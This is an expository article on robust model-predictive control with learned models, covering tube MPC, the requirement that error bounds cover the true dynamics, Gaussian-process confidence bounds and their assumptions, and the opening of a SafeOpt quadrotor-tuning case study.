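# Robust model-predictive control with learned models and the requirement that predictions cover the true dynamics

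## Planning with a learned model, and why its error bounds must hold

Model-predictive control (MPC) steers a machine or an industrial process by repeated short-range planning. The controller uses a model to predict the effects of short sequences of actions, picks the best sequence, applies only its first action, and plans again from the state the machine has actually reached. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) describes MPC as the leading technique for systems with several variables and hard limits, with uses in robots, chemical reactors, buildings and power electronics. Robust MPC accepts a plan only if the plan respects the limits for every model error within a stated bound. This makes a safety guarantee possible with an imperfect model, including one that the controller learns from data while it runs, but the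 guarantee holds only if the machine's true behaviour lies inside the bound. This condition is called coverage, and many papers call a model that meets it well calibrated.

### The planning loop and its model

Control theory describes a system by its state x, the list of numbers that matter at one moment, and by the input u that the controller can set. For a car, the state is its position, heading and speed, and the input is the steering and throttle. The dynamics f give the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). Constraints limit both the state and the input. The car has to stay in its lane, and its wheels turn only so far.

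At each step of MPC, the controller measures the state and searches over input sequences of a fixed length, called the horizon. Among the sequences whose predicted states all satisfy the constraints, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. It applies the first input, discards the rest, and repeats the process. Small prediction errors accumulate within a plan but not from one plan to the next, because each plan starts from a new measurement.

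Everything hangs on f, and nobody has f exactly. Scampicchio and colleagues take a robot arm as their example. Its equations of motion leave out contact with the surroundings, the moments of inertia in them are estimates, and mechanical stress changes the arm over time. A common way to handle this is to write the dynamics as a sum, as Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, do:

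f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

Here h is a model available in advance, say from textbook physics, and g is its error, a fixed but unknown function. Learning the dynamics means estimating g from recorded transitions. For each transition, the difference between the measured next state and the one h predicts is a noisy sample of g at the current state and input.

### Why one best guess misleads a planner

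The simplest way to use the data is to fit a single function to g, add it to h, and plan as if the resulting model were correct. But the planner searches for the inputs with the best predicted outcome, rather than testing the model at typical points. A predicted outcome can be good because the plan is good, or because the model's error makes the plan look better than it is. A longer search is more likely to find such errors.

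Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will develop under a sequence of actions. In one task, the planner had to find a way through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, it sampled 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, then sampled the next round's sequences around those. The researchers executed the current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plans failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

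Two obvious defences did little. Restricting actions to the range in the training data cut that 52% to 37%, but it changed nothing on a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Using the model's own predictions to detect bad plans also failed, because the predicted cost separated failures from successes about as well as chance. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. Users could not tell from the model's output which group a combination belonged to, and Tian and colleagues found out by running the plans.

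A learned model can make large errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it. Small errors also matter because they accumulate as the planner rolls the model forward. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) attributes this problem to action sequences unlike any in the training data. *SAFER* (2026), on autonomous driving, also finds the danger in regions where the model had no training. One remedy is to collect the planner's failures and retrain on them, which raised success on the harder setting of the cube experiment from 83.4% to 88.6%. This is reasonable in a simulator but unsuitable for a machine that a single failure can wreck.

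### Planning for every error within a bound

In robust MPC, the engineer states a bound on the prediction error, and the planner has to find inputs that work for every error within that bound, rather than only for a single best guess. The method grew out of work in control theory on disturbances such as gusts of wind, and David Mayne and colleagues developed the form known as tube MPC. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) presents tube MPC for linear systems, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where A and B are known matrices and the disturbance w can take any value in a known bounded set W.

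A system with a single number as its state is enough to show the steps. Let

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + g, with |g| at most 0.1,

and let the constraint be that x never exceeds 1.

The planner uses a nominal model, which is the same system without the error: z(t+1) = z(t) + v(t). The real state x can differ from the nominal state z by at most 0.1 after one step, 0.2 after two, and 0.3 after three. The reachable set at each step is the interval around z that contains every state the system could be in, and the tube is the sequence of these sets along the plan. After ten steps the tube extends 1.0 to either side of z, so a ten-step plan would have to bring its nominal state down to 0 to be sure that the real state stays below 1.

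Feedback stops this growth. The controller commits in advance to correcting half of any gap at each step, so that the real input is u = v − 0.5(x − z). Subtracting the nominal model from the real one gives an equation for the gap e = x − z:

e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + g

The largest possible gap now grows from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175, and never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. For a linear system with feedback matrix K, the gap after i steps lies in the sum of the sets W, (A+BK)W, ..., (A+BK)^(i−1)W, and a stabilizing K keeps that sum bounded. Optimizing over all feedback rules during operation would be less cautious, but Raković and Mayne say this is usually prohibitively difficult. With the rule fixed beforehand, the online problem is hardly more complex than in ordinary MPC.

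The next step, constraint tightening, keeps the nominal plan away from the limit by the size of the possible gap. In the example, the plan may go to 0.9 at the first step and 0.85 at the second, and a plan that settles near the limit has to stop at 0.8. Inputs need a margin too, because the correction can use up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the available input. If the machine limits |u| to 0.5, the nominal plan can use only 0.4.

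| Step | Largest gap without feedback | Largest gap with feedback | Tightened limit for the plan | Highest real state if \|g\| can be 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.075 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 1.0875 |
| Long run | no limit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A plan of finite length could still end just before an unavoidable failure, such as with a car at full speed a few metres from a wall. Robust MPC therefore requires the last reachable set to lie inside a safe set, a region in which a known backup controller keeps the system within its constraints. In the example, the interval from 0.6 to 1.0 is a safe set under the backup rule u = −0.5(x − 0.8). The rule moves the state from 1.0 to 0.9 and from 0.6 to 0.7, and the error can shift it by at most 0.1 in either direction, so the state stays in the interval. For a car, Koller and colleagues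 suggest a simple linear controller that holds it in a small region at the centre of the lane. Most methods take the safe set and its controller as given, which is a substantial assumption. The same group wrote in an earlier conference paper, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), that such a pair is difficult to find for general dynamical systems.

Together, these pieces give recursive feasibility, meaning that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at the next step. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, prove this by constructing the next plan. They drop the input just used from the current plan and append one step of the backup controller. The real state may be up to 0.1 away from its prediction, which shifts the rest of the plan by up to 0.05 at the following step and 0.025 at the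 one after. The old plan had margins of 0.15 and 0.175 at those two steps. Both are now one step closer, so the required margins fall to 0.1 and 0.15, which frees exactly the 0.05 and 0.025 that the shift needs. The optimizer may find a better plan, but it can always use this one. Mayne, Seron and Raković, in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005), gave the optimizer more room by letting it choose the nominal plan's starting state as well as its inputs.

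### The coverage requirement

The last column of the table shows what happens if the bound is wrong. The planner assumes |g| ≤ 0.1 and lets its nominal state settle at 0.8. If the real error can be 0.15, the gap can grow towards 0.15/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3, and the real state towards 1.1. The safe set also fails because the backup rule now leads from x = 1 to 1.05 in the worst case. The planner's calculation is correct for systems that satisfy the assumed bound, but the real system does not satisfy it.

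Stated formally, a model with error bounds assigns to each state and input a set F(x, u) of possible next states. Coverage is the property that

f(x, u) ∈ F(x, u) for every state x and input u in the operating region.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) define a well-calibrated model this way in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. The model set consists of the dynamics functions that the data and the bounds allow. The safety argument has two premises: the plan satisfies the constraints for every function in the model set, and the true dynamics are in that set. It follows that the plan satisfies the constraints on the real machine.

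The first premise follows from optimization and set arithmetic, and a computer can check it. The second is an empirical claim about the real system. Without it, we cannot conclude that the system will stay within the limit. Nor can we conclude that it will fail, because an error of 0.15 does no harm if it always pushes the system away from the limit. Koller and colleagues describe their safety constraints as only "as reliable as our statistical model".

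A huge bound would cover almost anything, but it would make the controller conservative, meaning more cautious than the true system requires. With |g| ≤ 0.5 in the example, the tube is 1.0 wide on each side and the plan has to stop at 0. If x also had to stay at or above 0, a controller could satisfy the constraints only by aiming at 0.5 at every step, which would keep the next state between 0 and 1. With any larger bound, no safe set would exist, because the possible next states after any input would span a wider range than the constraints allow.

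A learned model's error bounds also have to cover the true dynamics at the points the planner picks, so good average accuracy is not enough. A bound that holds for 99% of randomly chosen test transitions may fail at exactly the inputs an optimizer selects, for the reason the world-model experiments showed.

### One probability for the whole run

Bounds derived from noisy data hold only with some probability, and the strength of the guarantee depends on whether that probability applies to all time steps jointly or to each one separately. Koller and colleagues require a joint guarantee that the system satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Many other methods use chance constraints, which typically require a probability of at least 1 − δ at each time step separately.

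A guarantee that each step is safe with probability 99% is much weaker than the same guarantee for a whole run. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them safely is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and a controller that acts 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. For a 99% chance of safety over the whole run, the chance of failure at each step would have to be about 1 in 100,000. If failures are correlated, the run may go much better, but we can't tell how much better from the per-step probability alone.

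A joint guarantee can hold for an unlimited time because g is a fixed function. The noise in the measurements may produce bounds that miss it, but if the bounds contain g everywhere, they contain it at every step of every plan. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the requirement as

|f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(x, u)

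where μₙ is the model's mean prediction after n measurements, σₙ its uncertainty, and βₙ a multiplier that turns the uncertainty into an error bound. (For a state with several components, the left side adds up the errors in all of them.) With probability at least 1 − δ the inequality has to hold for all states, all inputs and all n together. The usual source of μₙ and σₙ is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and an uncertainty for an unknown function at every input. In a talk the following year, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2018), in *Safe model-based learning for robot control*, carried the same demand over to MPC: the predicted sets should contain the true dynamics at all time steps with high probability.

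Scampicchio and colleagues point out that worst-case methods need bounded noise and can be overly conservative, while probabilistic methods such as chance constraints can handle unbounded noise and leave more room for performance. With unbounded noise, however, no controller can guarantee that the constraints hold for all time, because some violation will eventually occur.

### Why data alone cannot supply the bound

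For an arbitrary g, measurements alone cannot give an error bound. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, explain that infinitely many functions pass through the same finite set of data points and can differ by any amount between those points. Even noise-free measurements therefore leave the error unbounded away from the data. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in control, if the dynamics can jump, a slight change in the controller can lead to drastically different behaviour that cannot be predicted from any amount of nearby data.

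Bounding the function between measurements requires some assumption about its regularity. Milanese and Novara assume a limit on how steeply the function can change, which is in effect a Lipschitz constant. Each measurement then constrains the function nearby. Suppose that in the example the error g depends on x, that an exact measurement at x = 0.5 gave 0.02, and that the slope is at most 0.2. At x = 0.8 the error must lie within 0.02 ± 0.06, so it is at most 0.08. At x = 1 it could be 0.12, which exceeds the bound of 0.1. Each measurement gives an upper and a lower limit at every point, and the tightest guaranteed bounds there are the lowest of the upper limits and the highest of the lower ones.

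The result is reliable only if the assumed slope limit is correct. If the true slope can reach 0.5, the error at x = 0.8 could be 0.17. Data can refute such an assumption but never confirm it. For example, two exact measurements 0.1 apart that differ by 0.05 rule out a slope limit of 0.2. But as Milanese and Novara stress, later data may contradict an assumption that fits all the data so far. Other measures of regularity have the same weakness. Finite data in general yield only an underestimate of the complexity norm used in many Gaussian-process bounds, according to *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

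Yang and colleagues give a different argument for why regularity is needed. A controller that explores safely can collect data only inside the region already known to be safe. To enlarge that region, it has to reduce the model's uncertainty outside it, and data from inside can do that only if the dynamics have some continuity. Their algorithm deletes every transition that no function with the assumed Lipschitz constant could produce. If the constant is too small, the algorithm may delete the true transition, so that the model no longer covers the true dynamics, whereas a constant that is too large only leaves the model more uncertain than necessary.

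### Keeping learning out of the safety argument

Aswani and colleagues avoid relying on learned error bounds by maintaining two models. The optimizer uses a linear model with an error bound W, fixed in advance, to determine which plans are safe, and a learned model, which they call the oracle, to choose the best of those plans. It feeds the same input sequence through both models, calculates the cost from the oracle's predictions, and imposes tightened constraints on the linear model's predictions. The proof of recursive feasibility does not depend on the oracle, which can be a neural network, a regression or any other model. Even if the oracle's predictions are wrong, the constraints hold as long as the linear model's true error stays within W.

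They tested this on a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors. When they deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable, so that it learned wrong corrections, the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. This experiment is the right one for the claim, though it doesn't give a failure rate. When the learning worked normally, the quadrotor overshot less than under ordinary linear MPC and could catch ping-pong balls that a person threw to it. In a single-room test of heating and cooling, the method used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler ones. Computation was slower than with linear MPC, taking 0.9 seconds per step instead of 0.3 in a simulated jet-engine compressor.

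The coverage requirement remains, but it now applies to W. Aswani and colleagues consider the assumption mild because a continuous error on a bounded region always has some bound. This shows that a valid W exists, but not that the engineer has chosen one. They suggest computing W from the residuals of model fitting, but residuals describe the error only at the data points. For the compressor, they derived W from the true equations, which is possible only when those equations are known, and added a "safety margin" chosen by judgement. A large W can make the safe set empty, and then there is no controller to run.

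Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, carry the separation further. They let any learning algorithm propose an input, use robust MPC to check whether a safe path to a target set remains, and change the input as little as necessary if not. The learning algorithm therefore does not have to account for safety. Koller and colleagues argue that safety filters of this type can make the motion oscillate, because a learner detached from the safety check may keep steering towards the constraints while the filter keeps pushing it back.

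The larger drawback of a fixed bound is that it does not loosen as the controller collects data. Suppose that months of data in the one-number example, together with a sound regularity assumption, show that |g| is at most 0.02 everywhere the controller operates. The two-model controller would use the data to choose better plans but would still stop at 0.8. A planner that used the learned bound in its constraints could go to 0.96, but it would be safe there only if the learned bound covers g.

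## How a Gaussian process gives error bounds that hold with high probability

Short formulas give the prediction μ and the uncertainty σ of a Gaussian process (GP). The multiplier β needed for the error bound βσ to cover g depends on assumptions about g and the noise, only some of which can be tested with data.

### Regression with a kernel

Let z = (x, u) stand for a state and an input together, so that g(z) is the error of the prior model at that point. For now g is a single number; a state with several components needs one GP for each. A GP treats the values of g at any finite set of points as jointly Gaussian random variables. Before any data, each value has mean zero, and a function called the kernel, k(z, z′), gives the covariance between g(z) and g(z′). A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

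k(z, z′) = s² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The variance s² sets the typical size of g, and the length scale ℓ sets how far a measurement's influence reaches. With s = ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. The Matérn kernels, another common family, allow rougher functions.

The data are n measurements yᵢ = g(zᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is noise. Let Kₙ be the matrix of covariances between the measured points, kₙ(z) the vector of covariances between z and those points, and λ the noise variance that the regression assumes. Bayes' rule then gives the mean and variance of g(z) after the measurements:

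μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value and falls as measurements accumulate nearby. It depends on where the measurements are but not on their values, so a measurement that contradicts the model reduces σ just as much as one that agrees with it.

As an example with one measurement, let z be a single number, s = ℓ = 1, and the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1, so λ = 0.01. The measurement at z = 0 gives 0.5. The covariance between the points 0 and 1 is e^(−0.5) = 0.607, so the mean at z = 1 is 0.607 × 0.5 / 1.01 = 0.30. The variance there is 1 − 0.607²/1.01 = 0.64, so σ is 0.80. The measurement reduces σ from 1 to 0.10 at z = 0, but σ is still almost 1 at z = 3.

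### What two standard deviations mean

A common error bound is μ ± 2σ, which at z = 1 is the interval from −1.3 to 1.9. Under the GP's assumptions, g(1) lies in this interval with a probability of about 95%. Safe control needs a bound that holds at all points for one particular function, but this probability applies to a single point and to functions drawn at random from the GP.

Even for random functions, a joint guarantee needs a multiplier larger than 2. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, prove that for a set of N points, the multiplier √(2 ln(Nπ²t²/6δ)) at step t covers all points and all steps together with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 points and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 4.6 at the first step and 7.0 at the thousandth.

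A larger multiplier does not change what the probability refers to. In the Bayesian reading, it is an average over all the functions that the GP might have produced. The frequentist reading treats g as fixed, as it is for a given robot arm, and the probability comes from the noise. If engineers repeated the data collection many times on the same arm, the bounds would contain g in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. A Bayesian 95% doesn't imply this, because it could be an average over some machines on which the interval nearly always holds and a few on which it nearly always fails. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that in safe learning the only randomness is in the data, so the bounds have to be frequentist.

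### The kernel's function space and the norm bound B

Frequentist theory replaces the distribution over functions with a limit on how complex g can be. Each kernel has its own space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The space contains every weighted sum of kernel bumps, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, cᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The norm of such a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ)

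The norm is small for functions that vary slowly compared with the length scale and large for functions that vary quickly. With the kernel from the example, a function with a norm of 0.5 can equal 0.5 at both z = 0 and z = 0.1, but a function that falls from 0.5 to −0.5 between those points must have a norm of at least 10.

The theory assumes that g belongs to this space and that its norm is at most a known number B, the norm bound. Even before any measurement, this limits |g(z)| to B√k(z, z) and, for a squared-exponential kernel with s = 1, the slope to B/ℓ. The norm bound therefore implies a Lipschitz constant, and it also limits finer wiggles that a Lipschitz constant would permit.

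This assumption excludes the functions that the GP describes. Srinivas and colleagues note that a random function drawn from the GP is almost surely too rough for the kernel's space and has an infinite norm. The Bayesian and frequentist guarantees therefore cover different functions, and neither implies the other. In the frequentist theory, the GP is only a way to calculate μ and σ. Scampicchio and colleagues show that ordinary curve fitting gives the same μ, as the function that minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty of λ‖f‖².

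### Three formulas for β

The theorem that gives the joint guarantee |g(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βₙσₙ(z) for a fixed g comes from research on optimizing an unknown function through noisy trials, where the algorithm also chooses its next point from earlier results. The three best-known versions differ in βₙ:

| Proved by | βₙ | Noise | Assumed λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | √(2B² + 300 γₙ ln³((n+1)/δ)) | never larger than a known limit | the square of that limit |
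| Chowdhury and Gopalan | B + R √(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) | sub-Gaussian | 1 + 2/T, for a run of T steps |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) | sub-Gaussian | any positive number |

Noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter R if its average is zero and large values are at least as rare as under a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that never exceeds R in magnitude meets this condition. In the second and third formulas, the term B accounts for what the data leave undetermined about g, and the square root accounts for the noise. The bound grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the term 2 ln(1/δ), which is inside the square root, from 6 to 18.

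The remaining quantity, γₙ, is the maximum information gain. The information that n measurements carry about g is ½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ), and γₙ is the largest value of this expression over all choices of n points. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm from the earlier formula and allowed sub-Gaussian noise. Their β still contains γₙ, which is a worst case and often hard to calculate. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, observed that a controller needs its bound only after the data are collected, so they used the determinant for the measured points, which can be computed directly, instead of γₙ.

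This matters because controllers tend to collect repetitive data. With λ = 1, a hundred measurements at the same point carry 2.3 units of information, while a hundred measurements far enough apart to be almost uncorrelated carry 35. A formula with γₙ must cover the widely spaced measurements even when the actual ones were all taken at the same point.

The third formula is the oldest of the data-dependent ones. Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori proved it in a doctoral thesis. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas gave a simpler proof in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) and noted that most later work had overlooked the formula. It is never worse than Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound, and Fiedler and colleagues showed in 2024 that it agrees with the data-dependent formula from 2021 when λ is below 1.

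### Why the bound holds at every point and every step

Substituting yᵢ = g(zᵢ) + εᵢ into the formula for μₙ splits the prediction error into two parts:

μₙ(z) − g(z) = [kₙ(z)ᵀ(Kₙ + λI)⁻¹gₙ − g(z)] + kₙ(z)ᵀ(Kₙ + λI)⁻¹εₙ

where gₙ lists the true values at the measured points and εₙ the noise. The bracket is the error that would remain with perfect measurements. In the kernel's space, g(z) is the inner product of g with the bump k(z, ·), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that the bracket is at most ‖g‖σₙ(z), and so at most Bσₙ(z).

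The same inequality bounds the noise part by σₙ(z) Nₙ/√λ, where Nₙ measures the accumulated noise relative to the spread of the measured points. Nₙ does not depend on z, so a single limit on Nₙ bounds the noise part at all points simultaneously, including unmeasured ones.

The limit on Nₙ has to hold at all steps, and this part of the proof resembles an argument about betting. Fix some function f and imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. After each measurement, the wealth changes by the factor exp(f(zᵢ)εᵢ/R − f(zᵢ)²/2). Sub-Gaussian noise makes the expected factor at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. This remains true if the controller picks zᵢ on the basis of earlier measurements, because the noise in the next measurement is still unpredictable. Averaging the wealth over many functions f, drawn from a suitably scaled GP, gives

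exp(Nₙ²/2R²) / √det(I + Kₙ/λ)

By Ville's inequality, a wealth that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows in expectation has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expression above therefore stays below 1/δ forever. Taking logarithms gives

Nₙ² ≤ R² (ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) for all n

and dividing Nₙ by √λ produces the second term of the third formula. A GP appears here as a device for averaging, and nothing in the argument requires g to be random.

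### The example with a rigorous β

In the example with one measurement, let B = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With λ = 0.01, the third formula gives β = 1 + √(ln 101 + 2 ln 20) = 4.3. The error bound at z = 1 is 4.3 × 0.80 = 3.4, compared with 1.6 for two standard deviations.

| Bound on g(1) | Centre | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound alone, no data | 0 | 1.0 |
| β = 2 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.30 | 149 |
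| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, λ = 0.01 | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Separate terms for missing data and noise | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The bound of ±3.4 is correct but useless here, because B = 1 already implies that g(1) lies between −1 and 1. A sensible controller would use the tighter limits. Most of the excess comes from the noise term, which contributes 3.3 to β and is then multiplied by σ = 0.80. This σ is large mainly because there are no data near z = 1. The actual noise shifts the prediction at z = 1 by only 0.6 times its own size. With 95% probability its size is below 0.27, so the shift is at most 0.16.

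In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) avoid this waste by bounding the two parts separately. Their bound is B times a slightly reduced σ, plus a term for how strongly noise can affect the prediction at that point. The last row of the table applies this idea to the single measurement. With more data, they have to cover the operating region with a grid to make the noise term hold everywhere, and a finer grid makes the multiplier larger.

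The half-width also depends on λ, which the theorem allows to differ from the true noise variance. In the example, increasing λ a hundredfold cuts the half-width from 3.4 to 1.1. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the best choice of λ was unclear.

Near data, the rigorous bounds are much more useful. If the controller measures g at z = 1 itself, the half-width with λ = 0.01 is 0.42 after one measurement, 0.15 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred. Over the same range, β rises only from 4.3 to 4.9.

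Simulations suggest that such bounds are conservative but usable. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements. Their β was between 4.2 and 5.0, depending on the kernel and δ. Even with δ = 0.1, which allows a 10% chance of failure, the bounds contained the whole function every time. The researchers then used a bound with δ = 0.001 in an existing robust MPC method to control a mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force. Prior knowledge only placed the force within ±7. After 100 measurements, the constraints tightened with the learned bound left the planner much more room than those based on prior knowledge. However, the researchers had generated the force from the same kernel with a known norm, which ensured that the bound's assumptions held. This cannot be ensured for a real machine.

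### How information gain limits uncertainty

Information gain also shows how long a model can remain uncertain at the points it measures. The information in n measurements can be added up one measurement at a time:

½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) = ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + σᵢ₋₁²(zᵢ)/λ)

The more uncertain the model is at a point, the more information a measurement there adds. In the example, the first measurement at a point adds 2.3 and a second at the same point adds only 0.34. The total from n measurements cannot exceed γₙ, so if γₙ grows more slowly than n, only a limited number of those measurements can be at points where the model is still very uncertain.

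The calculation is easy for the kernel k(z, z′) = zz′, whose functions are straight lines through zero. Let z lie between −1 and 1 and let λ be 0.01. Each measurement taken where σ is at least 0.1 adds at least ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 to the information gain, and the total gain after n measurements is at most ½ ln(1 + 100n). Ten such measurements would add at least 3.47, which exceeds the limit of 3.45 for n = 10, so there can be at most nine.

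The limit is weaker for more flexible kernels. Srinivas and colleagues show that if z has d components, γₙ grows at most like (ln n)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel and like a power of n for Matérn kernels. Since β also contains the information gain, a controller needs more measurements to get a small error bound than to get a small σ. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2 and a fixed λ, the standard analysis no longer guarantees that the average error bound shrinks once z has five or more components, and for most robots it has more than five. Whitehouse and colleagues restored the guarantee by increasing λ with the planned number of measurements, at a rate that depends on the kernel's smoothness. They also cite Tor Lattimore's result that the dependence of such bounds on information gain cannot be improved in general.

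The argument limits the uncertainty only at points that the controller measures, so a controller that stays in one place learns nothing about the rest. To reduce σ everywhere, the controller can always measure where σ is largest, which collects at least 63% of the maximum possible information. But a safe controller can take these measurements only in the region already established as safe.

### What the guarantee assumes, and what data can check

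The first assumption is that the engineer has the right kernel. Engineers usually fit the length scale and variance to data by maximizing the likelihood, and Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this maximization can stop at a poor local optimum. The theorem also assumes that the kernel is given in advance, and Fiedler and colleagues described how to account for the fitting as an open question. A length scale that is too short is safer than one that is too long, because the function space for a short length scale contains the spaces for all longer ones. But the same function has a larger norm under the shorter length scale, so B has to increase. For example, a single bump with norm 1 under ℓ = 1 has norm 1.23 under ℓ = 0.5.

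Assuming too long a length scale can break the guarantee. When Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a length scale of 0.2 and ran the regression with 0.5, six of 50 functions left the bounds in more than the 1% of data sets that δ = 0.01 allows. They found no excess failures when they generated the test functions by another common method, so passing a simulation is weak evidence if the simulated functions are easier to bound than the real one. A corrected bound that allows for a wrong kernel contained every function, but its average width was about 95, compared with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

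As with a Lipschitz constant, data can show that the norm bound B is too small but never that it is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues say that engineering knowledge is also hard to translate into a norm. Srinivas and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling it as needed. This works for an optimizer that can tolerate some bad trials, but with a safe controller, the first sign that the guess was too small might be a crash.

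Engineers can test the noise assumption better. Repeated measurements at one point show the typical size of the noise and any obvious dependence between successive values. They give less information about rare large values, and allowing for these can make the error bound much wider. In the bounds of Teutsch and colleagues, with δ = 0.05, a grid of 1,000 cells and a fixed data set, the noise multiplier is about 4.8 for sub-Gaussian noise but 200 if only the variance is known. Wind often causes correlated noise, since a gust can push a drone in the same direction for many steps. The standard theorem excludes such noise, but Teutsch and colleagues also give a bound that allows for it if the engineer can bound the correlations. If the noise itself is bounded, an error bound can hold with certainty instead of high probability, and *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression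 under bounded noise* (2026) derives a tight one.

For a state with several components, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, fit one GP to each component and divide δ by the number of components. The chance that any of the bounds fails is then at most δ, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are not independent. For six components, β in the example would rise from 4.3 to 4.8. Each component still needs its own kernel and its own B.

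The theorem also assumes that g does not change and that the measured points zᵢ are known exactly. Wear in a robot arm changes g, and a noisy position sensor causes the controller to record measurements at the wrong points. Repeating old measurements can reveal wear, but only after it has happened.

Even where the assumptions are plausible, engineers often don't use the resulting β because the older formulas gave values too large for practical control. Fiedler and colleagues list several controllers, including those of Berkenkamp and Koller, that used a hand-chosen constant instead. Such a constant may work well on a particular machine, but the theorem no longer guarantees coverage.

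## Tuning a quadrotor with SafeOpt, and the later test of its safety bounds

Engineers often know what form a controller should have but find good values for its settings only by trial and error on the machine. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) automated this search on a real quadrotor. Their Gaussian process (GP) modelled the performance J(a), a score for a whole test flight with the controller settings a. Each five-second flight gave one noisy measurement of J. They had no model of the aircraft, and their controllers did not use predictions to plan ahead.

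Coverage here therefore applies to the score J rather than to single transitions. The true score of every setting a must lie between the GP's lower bound μ(a) − βσ(a) and upper bound μ(a) + βσ(a). SafeOpt has no other safety mechanism, so it is a good case for studying what happens when the bounds are wrong.

The method is a version of SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which searches for the maximum of an unknown function by using a statistical model to choose each measurement. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that tuned controllers or robots this way on hardware. It dates the first such experiment, on a robot's gait, to 2007, and credits the quadrotor paper with bringing safe Bayesian optimization to control and robotics.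 Ordinary Bayesian optimization is risky on a real machine because the most informative settings are usually far from those known to work.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

The engineer supplies a threshold J_min and at least one starting setting known to score above it. A setting counts as safe if its true score is at least J_min. An unstable controller usually scores badly in a long enough trial, so the threshold should exclude unstable settings too.

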